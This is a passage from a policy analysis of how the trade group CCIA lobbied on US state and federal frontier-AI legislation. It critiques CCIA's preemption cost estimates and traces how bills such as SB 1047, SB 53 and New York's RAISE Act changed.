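Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) used a narrower method in *The State of State AI*, written for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum. They counted 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI. They left out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal statutes, and subjects such as elections and public education that are less likely to create duties for companies. About 9% of the 210 had become law, and most of those concerned government use of AI or state investment. Bills on frontier or foundation models made up 2.9% of the total, and bills in a separate AI safety category made up 5.4%.

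The larger count shows how busy legislators are, but the smaller one is more useful to a company planning its compliance budget. CCIA evidently knew of the narrower study, because it recommended the study in its 2025 landscape report. CCIA's own totals also vary. In October 2025 it told the White House in comments that 200 of the bills had passed, and a month later Wagener gave the figure as 131. The July cutoff may explain some of the gap.

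Neither count measures conflict between state laws. A Utah law on mental health chatbots and an Illinois law on therapists' use of AI add to the total, but a company can obey both, and neither applies to most companies. To show that state laws conflict, CCIA would need to find duties that one company can't meet at the same time.

CCIA released its next annual survey on the day of the panel. Jones (2026) wrote in the announcement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, that varying definitions, duties and enforcement standards "can increase compliance costs". That is surely true, but the announcement doesn't include an estimate of the increase.

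### The $600 billion estimate

Wagener estimated that preempting all state laws aimed at AI would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035, made up of $39 billion in cheaper contracts and $561 billion in extra tax revenue. He did not estimate the cost of the frontier laws separately.

The contract savings come from a short calculation:

1. The government will spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services contractors over ten years.
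2. Workers who use AI tools are 15% more productive, according to CCIA's own research.
3. Preemption would increase AI adoption at these firms by 20%.
4. 20% of 15% is 3%, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

The 20% is an assumption that Wagener introduces with "if" and gives no evidence for. The multiplication works only if he means that an additional 20% of all workers would start using AI. If 40% already use it and preemption raises that share by a fifth, only another 8% of workers would start using it. The productivity gain would then be 1.2%, and the savings about $16 billion. His estimate also requires contractors to pass all of their savings on to the government, which he expects competition to make them do.

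The tax estimate matters much more. Wagener started with a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI would raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He phased the gain in evenly, from about $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035, for a total of roughly $3.2 trillion. The federal government usually collects about 17.3% of GDP, which would be $561 billion of that total.

But Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, not of preemption. Wagener added the whole gain to the Congressional Budget Office's GDP baseline and labeled the result GDP "With Federal Preemption". He therefore compared a country that preempts state laws and gets every benefit of AI with one that doesn't preempt them and gets none for ten years. This contradicts his own evidence, since he says in his contract calculation that AI already makes the workers who use it 15% more productive.

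CCIA's justification is that without preemption, AI adoption "would likely slow significantly", pushing most of the domestic benefits past the ten-year window. Wagener gives three reasons: companies would delay products while adding state-specific features, separate rules would split the market, and the risk of lawsuits would make insurance more expensive. All three could happen, but he doesn't estimate the size of any of them. Even if most of the benefits were delayed, some would still arrive within the ten years.

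Wagener also calls the estimate conservative because he chose the lowest of four forecasts, the others ranging from $2.9 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Using the lowest forecast helps avoid overstating how much AI will help the economy, but not how much of that help depends on preemption, which Congress would need to know.

If preemption increased the gain from AI by a fifth, in line with the 20% Wagener assumed for contractors, the extra tax revenue would be about $112 billion instead of $561 billion. There is no particular reason to assume a fifth either. If state laws had little effect on adoption, the extra revenue could be close to zero.

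CCIA had published a much lower estimate six months earlier in *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), also written by Wagener.

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Productivity gain from using AI** | 25% | 15% |
| **Extra adoption from preemption** | 20% | 20% |
| **Contract savings** | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| **Forecast of AI's effect on GDP** | Goldman Sachs: 0.4 percentage points more growth a year | Penn Wharton: GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 |
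| **Extra GDP over the decade** | $1.2 trillion | About $3.2 trillion |
| **Extra tax revenue** | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| **Total** | Up to $269 billion | About $600 billion |

The total more than doubled even though the contract savings fell. In May, Wagener took 0.4% of one year's GDP, about $120 billion, and multiplied it by ten. But faster growth accumulates, so GDP would have been about 4% higher by the tenth year. The May figure was therefore too low for the forecast he used, and in November he let the gain build up. None of the increase came from new evidence about what state laws cost. In both estimates, he counted everything AI adds to the economy as a benefit of preemption.

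S&P Global (2025) reported the headline figure without these details, as the savings from a ten-year pause on state rules. The critics it quoted talked about consumer protection and states' authority instead of the arithmetic. A year later, Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the figure depended on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

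## How CCIA lobbied, how the bills changed and what critics said

CCIA asked governors to veto SB 1047, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and a broad Connecticut law, SB 5. Only Newsom did, vetoing SB 1047. CCIA also opposed SB 53, which Newsom signed. Even so, CCIA got much of what it wanted, because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both left out most of what it had attacked in earlier bills. But many others wanted the same changes, so it's hard to say how much CCIA contributed.

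The sequence of objections and amendments helps show what CCIA opposes. If it opposes particular bill designs, it should object less once legislators remove the clauses it attacked, whereas if it opposes any state regulation of developers, it should keep finding new objections.

### The SB 1047 veto

The day after the veto, CCIA commended Newsom for rejecting a "heavy-handed and misguided" bill and repeated its argument that SB 1047 held developers responsible for unforeseen uses of their technology. Newsom gave different reasons. According to Michigan Public's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley*, he wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in high-risk settings or used sensitive data.

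Newsom's second reason is close to CCIA's view that the law should address uses. His first reason, a concern about small models, could instead support a law that covers more developers. He also wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act.

Many organizations besides CCIA lobbied against the bill, including OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups representing Google and Meta. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress, led by Representative Zoe Lofgren, also opposed it in an August 2024 letter, which appears in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*. They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", and that it was unreasonable to expect developers to control completely what users do. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist,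 argued in *Fortune* that month that the bill would harm open-source development and academic research. But the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and dozens of current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign it.

Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the veto left companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He added that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public." He was disagreeing with CCIA, whose statement on the veto had endorsed voluntary measures from the White House and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Wiener was mostly right about enforcement, though a company that misleads customers about its safety practices can face a deception claim. He gave no evidence in his statement about how often voluntary commitments fail.

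### SB 53 and the October 2025 comparison

SB 53 turned some of those voluntary commitments into law. After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group co-led by Li, which recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections in June 2025. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes the bill as codifying safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, without imposing new liability for harms caused by AI. CCIA's main stated reason for opposing SB 1047 therefore no longer applied.

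CCIA asked for amendments to SB 53 rather than its defeat, and it kept objecting after Newsom signed the law. Two weeks later, two of its state policy managers, Aodhan Downey and Kyle Sepe, compared the law with RAISE in CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). They repeated the earlier joint letter's complaints about modified models and the focus on large developers. The second complaint resembles Newsom's reason for vetoing SB 1047. They also objected to the requirement to justify redactions.

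Amendments could have addressed all of these complaints, but Downey and Sepe also wrote that both measures put developers "under a regulatory microscope", which sounds more like an objection to oversight itself.

Their account of RAISE was less reliable. They repeated CCIA's June claims that the bill held developers liable for third parties' actions and removed protections against lawsuits, although legislators had dropped the clause on liability waivers four months earlier. Sepe may simply have reused old language, but a governor who relied on it would have misunderstood the bill.

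Downey and Sepe also called New York's threshold for harm "more stringent" than California's. RAISE covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, while California's threshold was more than 50. A higher threshold covers fewer incidents, so New York's was more lenient.

They had a stronger case when they complained that RAISE required safeguards against unreasonable risks but gave no criteria for choosing those safeguards. Hochul soon made a similar criticism when she signed RAISE, writing that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

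### How Hochul rewrote RAISE

Other trade groups were lobbying Hochul. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) names NetChoice, which represents online businesses, and the American Innovators Network. A week later, on November 20, CCIA (2025) said it had submitted testimony and a veto request.

Hochul proposed replacing almost all of the bill with the text of SB 53 instead of vetoing it, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators then won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, more detailed safety frameworks and a new state office to oversee developers. They gave up the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

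They also gave up a threshold based on computing costs and accepted California's revenue threshold. The old threshold would have covered Chinese developers and well-funded startups with little revenue. CCIA had criticized the revenue threshold for letting companies such as DeepSeek avoid the main duties, so this change moved RAISE away from what CCIA said it wanted.

The timing fits the view that industry pressure led to the rewrite, but Hochul had other reasons to want a milder law. California had just given her a template, and President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws eight days before she signed the bill. Tech:NYC (2025), a local trade group, called alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". Hochul later signed the amended text on March 27, 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).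 CCIA's letters on RAISE all predate the rewrite, so they don't show whether CCIA would accept the current law.

### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois is a better test of what CCIA opposes because SB 315 added one major requirement, an annual audit, to the California template. CCIA's veto request objected only to the audit, which suggests that it could tolerate the rest. Its argument against audits had also changed. In October 2025, Downey and Sepe wrote that requiring independent audits would add costs "without increasing safety". By June 2026, Megan Stokes was arguing that auditors needed recognized standards first. Legislators can address that objection without giving up on audits, which they could not do with the earlier one.

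Connecticut's SB 5 is harder to interpret. It has 39 sections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, and covers companion chatbots, automated hiring tools, social media and many other subjects. Its rules for frontier developers mainly protect employees who report catastrophic risks, and require large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. The law firm Freshfields describes these rules as narrower than California's or New York's, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation.

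CCIA opposed SB 5 at a March hearing. On May 7, Sepe asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, warning that it "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast. NetChoice had sent its own request the day before. Lamont signed the bill on May 27, although a year earlier he had helped defeat a different AI bill by threatening a veto over concerns about innovation.

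Because SB 5 is so broad, CCIA's opposition to it is little evidence of its view of the whistleblower rules. It is better evidence about CCIA's preference for regulating uses, because CCIA wanted a veto even though much of the law regulates particular uses. Those positions are consistent if CCIA only wants to punish people who misuse AI, but that would leave states with much less to regulate than the phrase "regulate uses" suggests.

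CCIA does not oppose every state technology bill. CCIA (2026) said that another Connecticut bill, SB 4, "moves in the right direction" on consumer data but needed fixes. It also worked with New Hampshire officials on a chatbot liability bill and said the final version included several improvements that stakeholders had recommended.

CCIA's objections narrowed as the frontier bills did, but it never endorsed any of them. That doesn't prove it opposes all such laws. A trade group gives up leverage if it endorses a bill while legislators are still negotiating, so CCIA may dislike the final bill less than its veto request suggests. It would help if CCIA described a state frontier law it could accept. In November 2025 Stokes asked for legislation that was "precise, risk-based, and workable in practice", but those criteria are too general to show which bills would meet them.

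### The federal route

CCIA has been more welcoming of federal efforts to limit state laws. On May 13, 2025, after a House committee proposed a 10-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI rules, CCIA (2025) quoted Schruers as "encouraged by the proposed moratorium on inconsistent AI regulatory processes."

That is hard to reconcile with his remark in December 2026 that preemption for its own sake was not the objective. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with a national standard, as the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed it, points out in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. Another trade group, the Consumer Technology Association, argued that the pause would give Congress time to write a national framework. But Congress would not have had to use that time, and companies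 free of state rules would have had less reason to press for federal ones.

The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. Opposition to preemption was weaker than that margin suggests. The Center for American Progress attributes the defeat largely to poor drafting and the Senate's budget rules. Senator Ted Cruz had tied the moratorium to broadband funding to satisfy those rules, and then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn to shorten it to five years. Blackburn abandoned the compromise, saying it could let large technology companies keep exploiting children and creators.

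That December, Trump tried a different approach, an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. A few weeks earlier, CCIA had published its case for preempting all state laws aimed at AI. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC responded that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He was right that an order cannot repeal a state statute, but lawsuits and funding threats can still influence legislators. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

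In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Schruers welcomed the proposals but did not mention preemption in his statement. Butler called them "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems" in EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026).

CCIA was more specific in June, when Trump signed another order on AI. It praised the order's "voluntary framework for evaluating frontier AI models" and its protections for confidential information (CCIA, 2026). CCIA had also favored voluntary measures when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 nearly two years earlier, and it still preferred them even though state bills had since become more modest.

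The FRONTIER Act would go further than a voluntary framework. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan began with a broader draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). NetChoice applauded the draft. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy declined to support it, saying in its *STATEMENT* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The sponsors then introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill in July.

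That bill would give CCIA a national standard, but the standard includes independent audits, which CCIA had just asked Illinois's governor to reject. Even the original preemption clause would have left states free to make rules for deployers and users and to protect minors, so companies would still have faced differing chatbot laws.

The November change to floor preemption makes the bill less attractive to CCIA because states could still pass stricter rules, and a company operating nationally might have to follow the federal law and several state additions. This is close to what Butler wanted, but Schruers asked on December 1 for a single standard for all 50 states. Keith reports that Utah's Doug Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze on state rules at the same event, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

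Trahan has not released the full text of the new version, so it is unclear who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

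### Criticism of the lobbying

Much of the harshest criticism is about groups other than CCIA. When Hochul signed RAISE, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, its Senate sponsor, accused "tech and venture capital" of trying to write their own safety laws. Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor, told City & State that legislators had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". He said some companies had been arguing that it was.

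The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, focused on Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts independently of candidates. The PAC's backers included Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Bores was the first target it named. The Tech Oversight Project did not accuse CCIA of taking part. CCIA's documented role in these state fights is ordinary lobbying through letters, testimony, veto requests and public statements.

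The Center for American Progress argues more broadly that large companies can afford to comply with different state laws but want preemption to escape scrutiny. It also blames companies for the patchwork of laws they complain about, because they opposed federal privacy bills that would have set common rules. But it concedes that smaller firms' worries about compliance costs "may not be baseless".

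That concession is sensible. CCIA's members pay it to defend their interests, so it has reason to emphasize the worst reading of a bill and leave out limits that would weaken its case. Its claims are worth checking against the bill's text, but who paid for an argument doesn't determine whether it is true. CCIA was wrong about RAISE's waiver clause in October 2025, since the clause was already gone, but it was right that auditors lacked recognized standards. Lofgren and her colleagues, who were not paid to represent CCIA's members, made a similar point about immature testing methods in 2024.

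Claims by supporters of regulation deserve the same scrutiny. Sneha Revanur founded Encode AI, a youth-led group that sponsored SB 53. When Newsom signed the bill, she said California had shown that "it's possible to lead on AI safety without stifling progress." Her claim was also a prediction, because the law hadn't taken effect yet.

AI companies disagreed about state AI bills. Anthropic gave SB 1047 cautious support and was the first major developer to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, still called federal standards "essential to avoid a patchwork of state regulations". OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047 but later endorsed Illinois's SB 315, including its audit provisions.

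These endorsements weaken the claim that large developers can't operate under the state laws, since Anthropic and OpenAI would have to follow them. The two companies may also have seen an advantage in making competitors adopt practices they already had. Their support is weaker evidence about the effect on open-weight models, because both keep the weights of their most capable models private. Meta's view is more relevant there, since it had published the weights of its Llama models. A Meta spokesperson called SB 53 "a positive step" toward balanced regulation.
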